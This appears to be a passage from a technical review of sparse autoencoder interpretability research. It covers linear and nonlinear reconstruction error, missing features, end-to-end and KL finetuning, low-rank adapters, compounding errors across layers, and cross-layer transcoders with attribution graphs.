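### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

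Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that the matrix predicts linear error, and the remainder nonlinear error. They measure the nonlinear part as the variance left unexplained after adding the prediction to the reconstruction:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2(\mathbf{x},\ \hat{\mathbf{x}} + B\mathbf{x}).$$

Suppose a dictionary has an FVU of 0.25 and the matrix predicts half of its error, so the linear and nonlinear parts are 0.125 each. If a wider dictionary has an FVU of 0.18 and the matrix predicts 30 per cent of its error, the linear part has fallen to 0.054 while the nonlinear part is almost unchanged at 0.126.

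Engels and colleagues found that as dictionaries grew wider at a fixed L0, the linear error fell and the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. They saw this at the middle layers with the most dictionaries, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and it also held on individual tokens. Raising L0 reduced the nonlinear error. At the other layers they examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, although they had fewer dictionaries there to establish the trend.

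To estimate how much of the error more latents could remove, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve with a floor to the FVU of the layer 20 dictionaries and a horizontal line to the nonlinear part. The floor was above the line, so the error has three components. In the example with an FVU of 0.25, if the fitted floor is 0.15, then 0.10 would disappear as the dictionary grew, and they attribute this part to absent features. Another 0.025 is linear error that would remain at any width, and 0.125 is nonlinear error. The boundary between absent features and lasting linear error is the least certain, because it comes from extending the curve to dictionaries that nobody has trained.

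Both kinds of error affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues replaced the layer 20 activations with their reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear error, and measured how much this undid the rise in loss caused by the reconstruction alone. Each kind of error undid a share roughly proportional to its size, though the linear error may have mattered slightly more than its size would predict. If the nonlinear error really stays constant as the dictionary gets wider, a wider dictionary with the same L0 will still damage the model's predictions.

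### Evidence of missing features

A direct way to test whether a dictionary lacks something is to add latents to it from a larger one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* and called the method stitching. They used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

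Adding a latent for a feature should reduce the error if the small dictionary lacks that feature, but if the feature is already there, the new latent counts it twice. For example, if a feature contributes a vector of length 1 and the small dictionary reconstructs 0.9 of it, the squared error is 0.01. Adding a latent that supplies the full vector brings the total to 1.9 and raises the squared error to 0.81.

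Leask and colleagues found both effects when they added latents from the dictionary of 1,536 latents to the one of 768, one at a time. Latents that pointed in a new direction, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary, tended to reduce the error, while those that resembled an existing latent tended to increase it. They call the first kind novel latents and the second kind reconstruction latents.

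They then converted each dictionary into the next larger one, from 768 latents up to 12,288, by first adding the novel latents and then swapping groups of similar latents for their counterparts. Both steps improved reconstruction on average. Adding novel latents raised L0, so some of the improvement could come from using more latents per token. But an extra latent improves reconstruction only if its direction matches something in the error, and many of the added latents met that condition. An earlier version, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, also found both novel and similar latents in Pythia-410M.

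Counting the larger dictionary's extra latents still overstates how many features the smaller one lacks. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can use nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it contains no information that the smaller one lacks.

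Leask and colleagues found signs that many latents in large dictionaries are at least partly combinations of simpler ones. They trained a second dictionary on the directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people and Germany. It used an average of four parts per latent and explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. Stitching is therefore good evidence that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, but it cannot show that the largest one was complete.

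The missing features likely include many for rare concepts. For example, the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had no latents for some London boroughs. Templeton and colleagues also examined chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They found that dictionaries were more likely to have latents for concepts that occurred more often, and that larger dictionaries had latents for some chemical elements that smaller ones missed.

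Each rare feature contributes almost nothing to FVU, but together they can contribute a lot. Suppose a model has a billion features, and the feature of rank $r$ accounts for a share of the variance proportional to $1/r$. A dictionary that perfectly captured the 10 million most important features would leave about 22 per cent of the variance unexplained, though no missing feature would account for more than about five billionths of the total. A high FVU could therefore mean that the dictionary misses a vast number of concepts, but it could equally come from dense noise that contains none.

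The training text also affects which features a dictionary misses. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 on 195,000 medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. These dictionaries explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than the corresponding Gemma Scope dictionaries, which were trained on much broader text, and recovered more of the loss. The matrix predicted less of the medical dictionaries' error, as expected if they had captured features that the broader dictionaries missed. Some of their latents represented specific medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis.

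Part of the gain may come from the narrow data. O'Neill and colleagues put every example in a uniform format so that the dictionary would not need many latents for layout. They conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features required for one domain. Their evidence does not fully support this, because a smaller linear error shows only that the dictionary misses less.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) tests for missing structure by checking whether changing one latent's activity would reduce the error. The paper applies this test to dictionaries that were trained on web text and then run on other kinds of text. The clearest failures came from latents that respond to formatting or byte-level information in web text but to whitespace in code. These dictionaries left useful structure from the code in the error. This happened in dictionaries of different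 sizes, and a dictionary's score on web text would not reveal it.

### Evidence of distortion

A dictionary can have a latent for every relevant feature and still make errors, because it may estimate a feature's direction or strength incorrectly. Engels and colleagues call this introduced error. They assume that an activation is a sparse sum of features with directions $\mathbf{y}_i$ and strengths $w_i$, plus a dense part that no small set of directions can express. If the dictionary has learned estimates $\hat{\mathbf{y}}_i$ and $\hat{w}_i$ for the $m$ most common features, the error is

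$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i\mathbf{y}_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \underbrace{\text{Dense}(\mathbf{x})}_{\text{dense part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i\le m}\left(w_i\mathbf{y}_i - \hat{w}_i\hat{\mathbf{y}}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced error}}.$$

For example, suppose two features with perpendicular directions are present at strengths of 5 and 2, and the dictionary estimates them as 4.5 and 2.4. It has detected both features, but the squared error is still $0.5^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.41$.

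Engels and colleagues propose that the linear error consists mostly of absent features and the dense part, while the nonlinear error consists mostly of introduced error. They tested this on artificial activations whose composition they knew. To make these, they took reconstructions from a Gemma dictionary and added noise to imitate the dense part. They then passed the artificial activations through the same dictionary and added noise to the new reconstructions to imitate introduced error. The amount of noise they added correlated with their method's estimates at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for introduced error.

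The method failed on another set of artificial data. Engels and colleagues built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, then removed some of the directions to imitate an incomplete dictionary. They added no noise or distortion, but the method still reported nonlinear error, which was largest when they removed an intermediate share of the directions. With so many overlapping directions, a matrix cannot separate the missing features from the rest, so missing features alone can produce nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues regard random directions as a poor imitation of real activations, but their successful test used directions from a dictionary with only 16,000 latents. If real features are much more numerous and overlap more, some of the nonlinear error could still come from missing features.

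A low nonlinear error also doesn't show that a dictionary is good. Since $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ equals the activation minus the error, the nonlinear error is the part of the reconstruction that is not a linear function of the activation, with its sign reversed. A dictionary that always output the mean would have no nonlinear error and would explain no variance. A useful dictionary has to switch latents on and off, which is a nonlinear operation, so it will produce some nonlinear error unless its reconstruction is perfect.

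Experiments suggest that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ only moderately. Engels and colleagues chose a dictionary whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new dictionary on each. The new dictionaries left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59 per cent for the nonlinear error. The latents for the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability, measured by how well a language model could predict where a latent would activate from a description of it. If the nonlinear error were pure distortion, one might expect a larger gap. The size of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation, as one would expect if it contained fewer features missing from the dictionary.

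The encoder chooses the active latents in a single step, so it may choose them poorly. Engels and colleagues replaced it with a search that selects latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error, keeping the dictionary and the number of active latents the same. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. Most of the nonlinear error therefore does not come from the encoder choosing the wrong latents, or at least not from mistakes that this search can correct. It may come from the dictionary's directions or from limiting each token to so few of them.

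Some of the error comes from earlier parts of the model. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the outputs of dictionaries on earlier components predicted 4 to 14 per cent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 per cent of the total error. This could help someone tracing a computation through several layers, where the error otherwise appears as an unexplained input.

### Dictionary errors compared with random errors

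In 2024 Wes Gurnee, an interpretability researcher, found that a dictionary's errors in GPT-2 small can do more harm than random errors of the same size. They should do less harm if the dictionary missed only what has no effect on the model's output. He replaced activations either with a dictionary's reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the original, on 2 million tokens. In the residual stream, the reconstructions raised KL divergence and loss by about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. For attention outputs, the ratio for KL divergence was only 0.9 to 1.7.

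Gurnee ruled out some simple explanations for why reconstructions do more harm than random errors. Shrinkage did not account for the gap in the residual stream. Errors on neighbouring tokens reinforcing one another did not account for it either, because when he replaced the activations of only one token in each text, the reconstruction still affected that token's prediction more than twice as much as a random error did. The gap also varied widely. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as a typical random error, and others were far worse. He found no correlation between the size of the gap and how common a token was.

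He concluded that dictionaries make systematic errors and may be missing important parts of what the model represents. But his random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, and real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In the earlier example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, an error of 0.3 along the sensitive direction raised the loss by 0.45 nats. A random error of the same length raises it by about 0.23 nats on average. In this example, a dictionary whose errors follow the directions the model uses would therefore look about twice as harmful as random errors, even if nothing else were wrong with it.

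In a related experiment, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel used more realistic random activations and moved each original activation towards another one. This introduces a different bias, because it also subtracts part of the original and weakens every feature in it. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided this bias by taking the difference between two other activations, scaling it to the length of the dictionary's error, and adding it to the original. They tried this with both real activations and random ones with the same mean and covariance.

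With these baselines, most of Gurnee's gap disappeared. At layer 6, dictionary errors and the new random errors had nearly the same effect on KL divergence for dictionaries with a wide range of L0. The match was looser at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain the differences between layers. They also compared averages, which could hide the minority of very harmful reconstructions that Gurnee found.

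The better baseline changes the explanation for the increase in loss, but splicing in the dictionary still raises the loss by exactly as much as before. The baseline also does not distinguish missing features from distortion. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is a mixture of features with positive and negative strengths. The dictionary's error could be such a mixture because the dictionary lacks some features, reconstructs others at the wrong strengths, or both.

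Lee and Heimersheim also tested dictionaries trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. These dictionaries' reconstructions are further from the original activations but change the predictions less. When they lengthened the reconstruction errors, the KL divergence stayed low until the errors reached a length of about 50, then rose sharply. The average distance between two activations at that layer is about 82. At least part of the harm to predictions therefore depends on the direction of the error, which training can change.

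## Can the lost performance be won back by further training?

Further training can remove between a fifth and about half of the rise in loss caused by splicing one dictionary into the model. Some researchers train the dictionary to preserve the model's predictions, and others adjust the model to work with the dictionary. Training the dictionary on a narrower kind of text also improves its scores without adding latents. A smaller rise in loss does not by itself show that a dictionary describes more of the model, because training can also make the dictionary or the model compensate for what the dictionary leaves out.

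### Training the dictionary on the model's predictions

Ordinary SAE training does not account for how later layers use the activations. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead trained dictionaries to preserve the model's output. At each training step, they replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, ran the later layers with their weights frozen, and adjusted the dictionary to reduce the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original model's. A sparsity penalty still limited the number of active latents.

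A dictionary trained this way can reach the right prediction by the wrong route. In the example from Claude 3 Sonnet, the answer "Sacramento" depended on a latent for the Los Angeles Lakers. A dictionary without that latent might learn to output some other vector that the later layers happen to turn into "Sacramento". The prediction would survive, but the steps leading to it would not be the model's own. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues also trained dictionaries with an extra term:

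$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}} + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \|\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(k)} - \mathbf{x}^{(k)}\|_2^2.$$

Here $\ell$ is the dictionary's layer and $L$ is the number of layers. The vector $\mathbf{x}^{(k)}$ is the activation at a later layer $k$ without the dictionary, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(k)}$ is the activation there with it. The extra term penalises differences at those later layers but not at the dictionary's own layer, so the dictionary can still drop anything that has no effect on later layers.

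The table shows some of their dictionaries for the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. All started with 46,080 latents.

| Training objective | L0 | Live latents | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Reconstruction | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
| Predictions | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

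The dictionary trained on reconstruction needed 69 active latents per token to reach a delta loss of about 0.145 nats, while the one trained on predictions needed 28. With the same number of active latents, both kinds of dictionary trained with the new objectives had less than 45 per cent of the delta loss of the ordinary kind, trained on reconstruction. Doubling the ordinary dictionaries' training data or widening them by two thirds brought no noticeable improvement, so they were not simply short of training. Training with the new objectives took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

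### A short finetune

Much of this benefit can be gained with less training time. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained dictionaries on 500 million tokens and added the KL term to the reconstruction loss only for the last 25 million. This reduced the delta loss by 20 to 50 per cent. On Gemma 2 2B, this method matched or beat training on both terms throughout when 40, 80 or 160 latents were active, and took about half the time. With 20 active latents, it did worse and was still improving when training ended.

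The saving can be much larger than half. Ordinary training can stop each forward pass at the dictionary's layer and reuse the activations for several dictionaries, while training on predictions has to run the whole model at every step. Karvonen estimates that for six dictionaries at a middle layer, training on predictions could take up to 48 times as much compute for running the model.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a suite of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, finetuned a few of their dictionaries in this way. Their objective is

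$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{finetune}} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{D_{\text{KL}} + 10^{-8}},$$

where MSE is the dictionary's squared reconstruction error. The researcher chooses $\beta$, the weight of the KL term relative to the reconstruction term, and Karvonen's version sets it to 1. The factor $\alpha$ puts the two terms on the same scale, which is necessary because Karvonen found that their sizes differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000. Training recalculates $\alpha$ on every batch but treats it as a constant when working out how to change the weights. Otherwise the KL divergence would cancel out of the formula.

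Suppose the squared error is 10, the KL divergence is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 1. Then $\alpha$ is 100 and the objective is 10. A change to the dictionary that raises the error to 10.2 and cuts the divergence to 0.09 lowers the objective to $(10.2 + 9)/2 = 9.6$. In general, when $\beta$ is 1, training will raise the error by a small percentage if that cuts the divergence by a larger percentage. The total also stays on the scale of the original reconstruction loss, so a sparsity penalty chosen for ordinary training keeps roughly the same strength.

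The evaluation section of *Gemma Scope 2* gives no scores from before and after this step, so Karvonen's scores remain the main evidence for the size of its effect. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the same finetune can also help transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input.

Karvonen ran the finetuned dictionaries through SAEBench, the suite of evaluations described earlier, and the results were mixed. ReLU dictionaries got better at matching single latents to known concepts and at changing one fact about an entity, such as a city's location, without disturbing others. They got worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. The changes for TopK dictionaries were smaller and less consistent. Karvonen suggests that ReLU dictionaries had more to gain because their sparsity penalty shrinks the strengths of latents.

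### Adjusting the model around the dictionary

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the dictionary alone and changed the model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of finetuning that adds a small correction to each weight matrix:

$$W\mathbf{x} \;\rightarrow\; W\mathbf{x} + AB\mathbf{x}.$$

Chen and colleagues froze the original matrix $W$ and trained only $A$ and $B$, using 15 million tokens, to bring the spliced model's predictions closer to the original model's. The matrix $B$ reduces its input to a few numbers, 64 in some of their experiments, and $A$ expands them again. The adapters had at most 3 per cent as many parameters as the model.

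In the experiments with Gemma Scope dictionaries, only the layers after the dictionary had adapters. Adapters on earlier layers would change the dictionary's input activations, and could lower the loss just by making more latents active. The adapters removed 30 to 55 per cent of the delta loss and left between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. They removed the largest share for dictionaries with few latents or a low L0 and for larger models, perhaps because the initial delta loss was higher in those cases. The adapters were still improving when training stopped, so a longer run might remove more.

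If adapters closed the same share of GPT-4's gap, its compute-equivalent would rise from 10 per cent to between about 18 and 32 per cent, based on the earlier scaling exponent of 0.154.

Training adapters is faster than training a dictionary on predictions from the start. On Gemma 2 2B, Chen and colleagues reached a loss of 2.57 nats in 12 hours with adapters, compared with 243 hours for a dictionary trained on predictions. But on Llama 3.2 1B, the dictionary trained on predictions eventually reached a lower loss than any adapted model. Karvonen found that finetuning the dictionary worked slightly better than adapting the whole model and much better than adapting only the later layers.

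After adaptation, the dictionary fits an altered copy of the model, which is a drawback for anyone auditing the original. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unacceptable for some uses. They reply that, with the dictionary inserted, the adapted model matches the original model's predictions more closely than the unadapted model does.

### Training on a narrower kind of text

The medical dictionaries of O'Neill and colleagues explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than Gemma Scope's, and the advantage held across a range of L0 values. The comparison was like for like in some respects, as both sets were JumpReLU dictionaries of the same widths for the same models.

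The training text was different, though, and the paper does not specify the text used for scoring. If the scoring text was medical, the medical dictionaries had an advantage because they had trained on similar text. The paper also does not mention holding out any text for scoring. The medical dictionaries trained on 49 million tokens from a collection of about 50 million, so if the scoring text came from that collection, they had probably seen most of it. This matters most for the widest dictionary, which had about a million latents.

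A fairer test would train another dictionary on 49 million tokens of general text and score both dictionaries on unseen medical and general text. This would separate the effect of specialising from the effects of testing on familiar text and of training on a different amount of it. The current result suggests that a specialised dictionary works better within its specialty, but it does not show that specialising recovers the performance lost on general text, where a medical dictionary would probably do worse than a general one.

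### Repair or compensation

Finetuning and adaptation may recover performance in two ways. The reconstruction may already contain the necessary information in a form that the later layers cannot use properly, and training may correct this. In that case, the original delta loss overstated how much content the dictionary lacked. Training may instead compensate for missing content by finding another way to produce similar predictions, in which case the new delta loss understates how much is missing.

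Further training recovers some of the lost performance without adding information. When a dictionary sits in the residual stream, the later layers get all their information about the text from its reconstructions. Adapters on those layers can make better use of the reconstructions, or estimate missing content from them, but they cannot retrieve what the dictionary discarded. Similarly, Karvonen placed a small linear map directly after the dictionary and achieved roughly 60 per cent of the gain from finetuning.

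This map must have made the reconstruction more accurate in the directions that matter to the later layers and less accurate in others. It could not have worked by reducing the squared error of a fully trained dictionary, because the decoder and the map together are just another linear decoder, which training on reconstruction could have found. We would expect this trade-off if part of the delta loss came from training on squared error, which treats all directions alike.

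The corrections were also simple. An adapter on only the layer after the dictionary achieved 88 per cent of the gain from adapting all later layers. Karvonen achieved more than half of the finetuning gain with a rank-2 change to the dictionary's weights. Such a change can shift the latents' directions only within a single plane, so it could not have added thousands of missing features. Combining several of these methods brought little further improvement, and Karvonen concludes that they correct the same source of error. But compensation could also be simple, so these results need to be combined with evidence about what happens inside the model.

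Activations at later layers provide some evidence about whether further training repairs the dictionary's errors or compensates for them. After a repair, these activations should be closer to the original model's, whereas compensation can improve the predictions while leaving the activations far from the original. Braun and colleagues compared dictionaries with about the same delta loss and found that those trained only on predictions had much larger errors at every later layer, which favours compensation. When training also included a term for later activations, the errors in later layers were very similar to an ordinary dictionary's, even though the new dictionary used about half as many latents per token. So at least part of the improvement does not require the later layers to compute the predictions differently.

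Chen and colleagues made the same check on 500,000 tokens. Their adapters brought the later activations closer to the original model's, but only slightly, so this is weak evidence for repair. Adaptation also increased the loss on 37 per cent of tokens. This is little evidence for or against repair, because a perfect repair would also restore the original model's mistakes.

Karvonen finetuned one dictionary on KL divergence alone and another on KL divergence plus squared error. They reached almost the same loss, but the first had a much larger squared error at the dictionary's own layer. Delta loss therefore cannot show whether a finetuned dictionary still represents the activations well, so reports of finetuning need to give FVU before and after.

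The latents can also change. Braun and colleagues found that two dictionaries with different random starts learned quite different latents when trained only on predictions, while ordinary dictionaries and those with the extra term learned similar ones. Bushnaq and colleagues found the same pattern in transcoders. The average cosine similarity between each latent and its closest match from another training run was 0.81 after training on reconstruction and 0.44 after training on predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have several equally good decompositions. At the least, a low delta loss does not identify one set of latents as the model's own.

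Karvonen measured how much the short finetune changed each latent's weights. In three of the four dictionaries he examined, the decoder changed more than the encoder. The encoder determines when a latent is active, so this result is consistent with latents responding to much the same things after the finetune but contributing slightly different vectors. The evidence is indirect, because similar weights don't guarantee similar activity. A direct test would compare which tokens activate each latent before and after the finetune.

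The clearest evidence of compensation comes from changing the transcoders' inputs after training. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their small language model with transcoders trained on KL divergence. In one version, each transcoder received the original model's activations, and in the other, it received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders. A faithful copy of each MLP should work about equally well in both.

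| Inputs during training | Lowest delta loss with the same kind of inputs | Delta loss with the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Activations containing earlier errors | 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |

The failure in the first row might only mean that the transcoders had never been trained on such errors. The second row is harder to explain that way, because these transcoders failed on the original model's activations. They had learned to rely on the errors of earlier transcoders, which Bushnaq and colleagues call a compensatory strategy. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains against this dependence by also passing activations from the sparse version through the original layers, and vice versa, and penalising any change in predictions.

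These transcoders were trained without a reconstruction term, so the result does not apply directly to Karvonen's finetune. A comparable test for an adapted model is to remove the dictionary, because adapters that only cancel the dictionary's errors should then make the model worse. Chen and colleagues found no consistent harm on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Without the dictionary, adaptation changed the score from 49.3 to 50.0 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, from 70.0 to 68.8 for the 9B model and from 72.1 to 72.7 for the 27B model. MMLU is a coarse test, and KL divergence on ordinary text would reveal smaller changes.

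Most of the gain from later-layer adapters, and from short finetunes that keep the reconstruction term, therefore seems to come from repairing distortion. For dictionaries trained only on predictions, compensation for missing content probably accounts for a substantial part of the gain. The loss that remains after adaptation is a better guide to missing content than the original delta loss, but it is imperfect. It may include distortion that the adapters had not yet learned to correct, and it leaves out any missing content they compensated for.

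Training on predictions can also change which features a dictionary represents, by moving latents from properties that hardly affect the output to properties that do. Braun and colleagues found a direction that had little effect on predictions. An ordinary dictionary represented it faithfully, but one trained on predictions and later activations did not. This change is an improvement for studying how the model makes typical predictions, but it could make the dictionary worse for finding a rare but dangerous behaviour, because an average KL divergence is as insensitive to rare features as an average loss.

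## What happens when dictionaries replace several layers at once?

Dictionaries that score well one at a time can badly damage a model when used together, because each later one receives activations that the earlier ones have already distorted. When Chen and colleagues inserted five dictionaries into Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, its loss rose to almost 10 nats, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

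Describing a computation from input to output nevertheless requires dictionaries at many layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used them to work out how an 18-layer research model at Anthropic completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One group of latents responded to "plays" and "sport" and promoted the names of sports, while another responded to Michael Jordan and promoted basketball. A dictionary at one layer could show that basketball latents were active there, but not how these two paths led to the answer.

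### How errors compound

In a single-layer test, the dictionary receives the model's original activation. With two dictionaries in place, the second receives an activation that the first has changed. Let $\mathbf{x}_2$ be the original activation at the second dictionary's layer, $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_2$ the one that actually arrives, and $D_2$ the second dictionary. The total error is then

$$\mathbf{x}_2 - D_2(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_2) = \big(\mathbf{x}_2 - D_2(\mathbf{x}_2)\big) + \big(D_2(\mathbf{x}_2) - D_2(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_2)\big).$$

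The first bracket is the error that a single-layer test measures. The second bracket comes from the distorted input, which the dictionary may handle badly because it was trained only on original activations. A small distortion can also push a latent across its threshold, which adds or removes that latent's whole contribution.

Errors from several dictionaries can also raise the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. If the loss curves upwards around the original activation and has no slope there, doubling an error quadruples the rise in loss. Suppose two dictionaries each raise the loss by 0.1 nats on their own. Together they raise it by 0.4 nats if their errors have identical effects on the later layers, and by about 0.2 if the effects are unrelated. The total could also be lower, for example if the second dictionary mostly discards what the first has already discarded.

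Chen and colleagues tested this with the Llama Scope dictionaries, which have 131,072 latents and an L0 of 50.

| Number of dictionaries | Layers | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 3.55 |
| 5 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | almost 10 |
| 7 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 | 7.83 |

With three dictionaries in place, Chen and colleagues trained the model to imitate its original predictions and reached a loss of 2.45 nats. The unmodified model's loss is probably lower. If so, without this training, three dictionaries raised the loss by more than 1 nat and seven raised it by more than 5. If the model's reducible loss were 0.5 nats, a rise of 1.1 nats would be equivalent to cutting its training compute to about 0.05 per cent of the original amount.

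Five dictionaries did more harm than seven, so the choice of layers must matter as well as the number. The larger sets do not simply add layers to the smaller ones, because Chen and colleagues spaced the dictionaries as widely as they could for each number. The set of five includes layers 6, 18 and 30, none of which are in the set of seven. Layer 30 is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the set of three also includes it and did far less harm. The gap between five and seven may also mean little. A model that does worse than token frequencies is confidently wrong, and its exact loss depends mainly on how confident it is. Adding dictionaries one at a time to a fixed set would separate the effect of their number from the effect of which layers they replace.

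Low-rank adapters brought the loss down to 2.45 nats with three dictionaries and 2.78 with seven. With seven, they removed at least 80 per cent of the damage, provided that the original model's loss is above about 1.5 nats, compared with only 30 to 55 per cent for single Gemma Scope dictionaries. Much of the multi-layer damage therefore probably came from layers and dictionaries receiving unfamiliar inputs. But an adapter between two dictionaries also changes the activations that the second one has to encode, so it could move information into directions that the second dictionary preserves.

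### Replacing a computation instead of a state

An SAE reconstructs its input, whereas a transcoder uses a layer's input to predict that layer's output. In McDougall and colleagues' version, the transcoder's encoder and decoder have the same equations as an SAE's, but training compares the result with the MLP's output instead of its input.

Replacing the layer with a transcoder is a stronger test than reconstructing its output with an SAE. Suppose an MLP adds a direction for "Austin" only when the input contains both "Texas" and "capital". An SAE on the output needs just one latent that recognises the Austin direction, because the MLP still runs and combines the two conditions. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so one of its latents has to detect the combination in the input. An accurate transcoder is therefore a candidate account of how the layer works, whereas an accurate SAE describes only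 what the layer produced.

Transcoders also make the connections between latents easier to trace. If researchers hold the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier token) fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on another is linear, so contributions from different latents add up.

The loss after replacing every MLP with a transcoder is not directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' figures, because their dictionaries replaced the residual stream. Information already in the stream can bypass a transcoder.

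Ameisen and colleagues used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}.$$

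Here $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ holds the latents that read from layer $\ell$, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the prediction of that layer's MLP output. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The design suits models that amplify the same information layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT reduced to latents at layer 1. However, the CLT's decoder is much larger. For a model with $L$ layers, it has about $L/2$ times as many parameters as the decoders of ordinary transcoders.

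### Running the whole replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues use the term "replacement model" for a model in which a CLT replaces every MLP and the attention layers run as usual. The CLT was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model its inputs contain its own errors from earlier layers, so the test includes the effect of those errors compounding.

Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents across all layers, with 88 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error averaged about 11.5 per cent across layers. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. Larger CLTs did better, and CLTs beat ordinary transcoders with the same total number of latents.

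The 50 per cent figure depends on the choice of prompts. To exclude trivial cases, Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts on which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80 per cent confidence. Because the original was right on all of these prompts, 50 per cent agreement means that the replacement model was right on half. Agreement should be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. Agreement is also a poor measure of the size of an error. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38, a tiny error can reverse their order, while an error that cuts a top probability from 0.75 to 0.45 may leave the top token unchanged.

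*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports much higher agreement. Its replacement model for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original's top token 98.7 per cent of the time. The prompts came from the memory tasks under study, 50 for each stage of a task. This result supports using the transcoders for those tasks, but it is not evidence that they are better than Anthropic's CLT on varied text.

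### Adding the errors back

The replacement model's errors make it a poor substitute for the original on any one prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's output and the CLT's prediction at every token, and add that error vector back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation layers at the values from the original run.

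When each dictionary's error is added to its prediction, the model with replaced layers matches the original exactly. Both models have the same input at the first layer, and the prediction plus its error equals the original output, so the next layer also receives its original input. The same argument applies at each layer up to the model's final prediction.

This match isn't evidence that the CLT is good, because even a CLT that always predicted zero would produce it. Its error vector would equal the whole MLP output, so adding that vector back would restore the model exactly. To judge the CLT, we need to know how much of the prediction depends on the error vectors.

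To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error vectors and the possible next tokens. Each connection's weight is the source's direct contribution to the target. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains where the errors came from. Earlier work on SAEs at several layers also added error terms to keep errors from compounding, and Chen and colleagues note that this made the circuits less interpretable.

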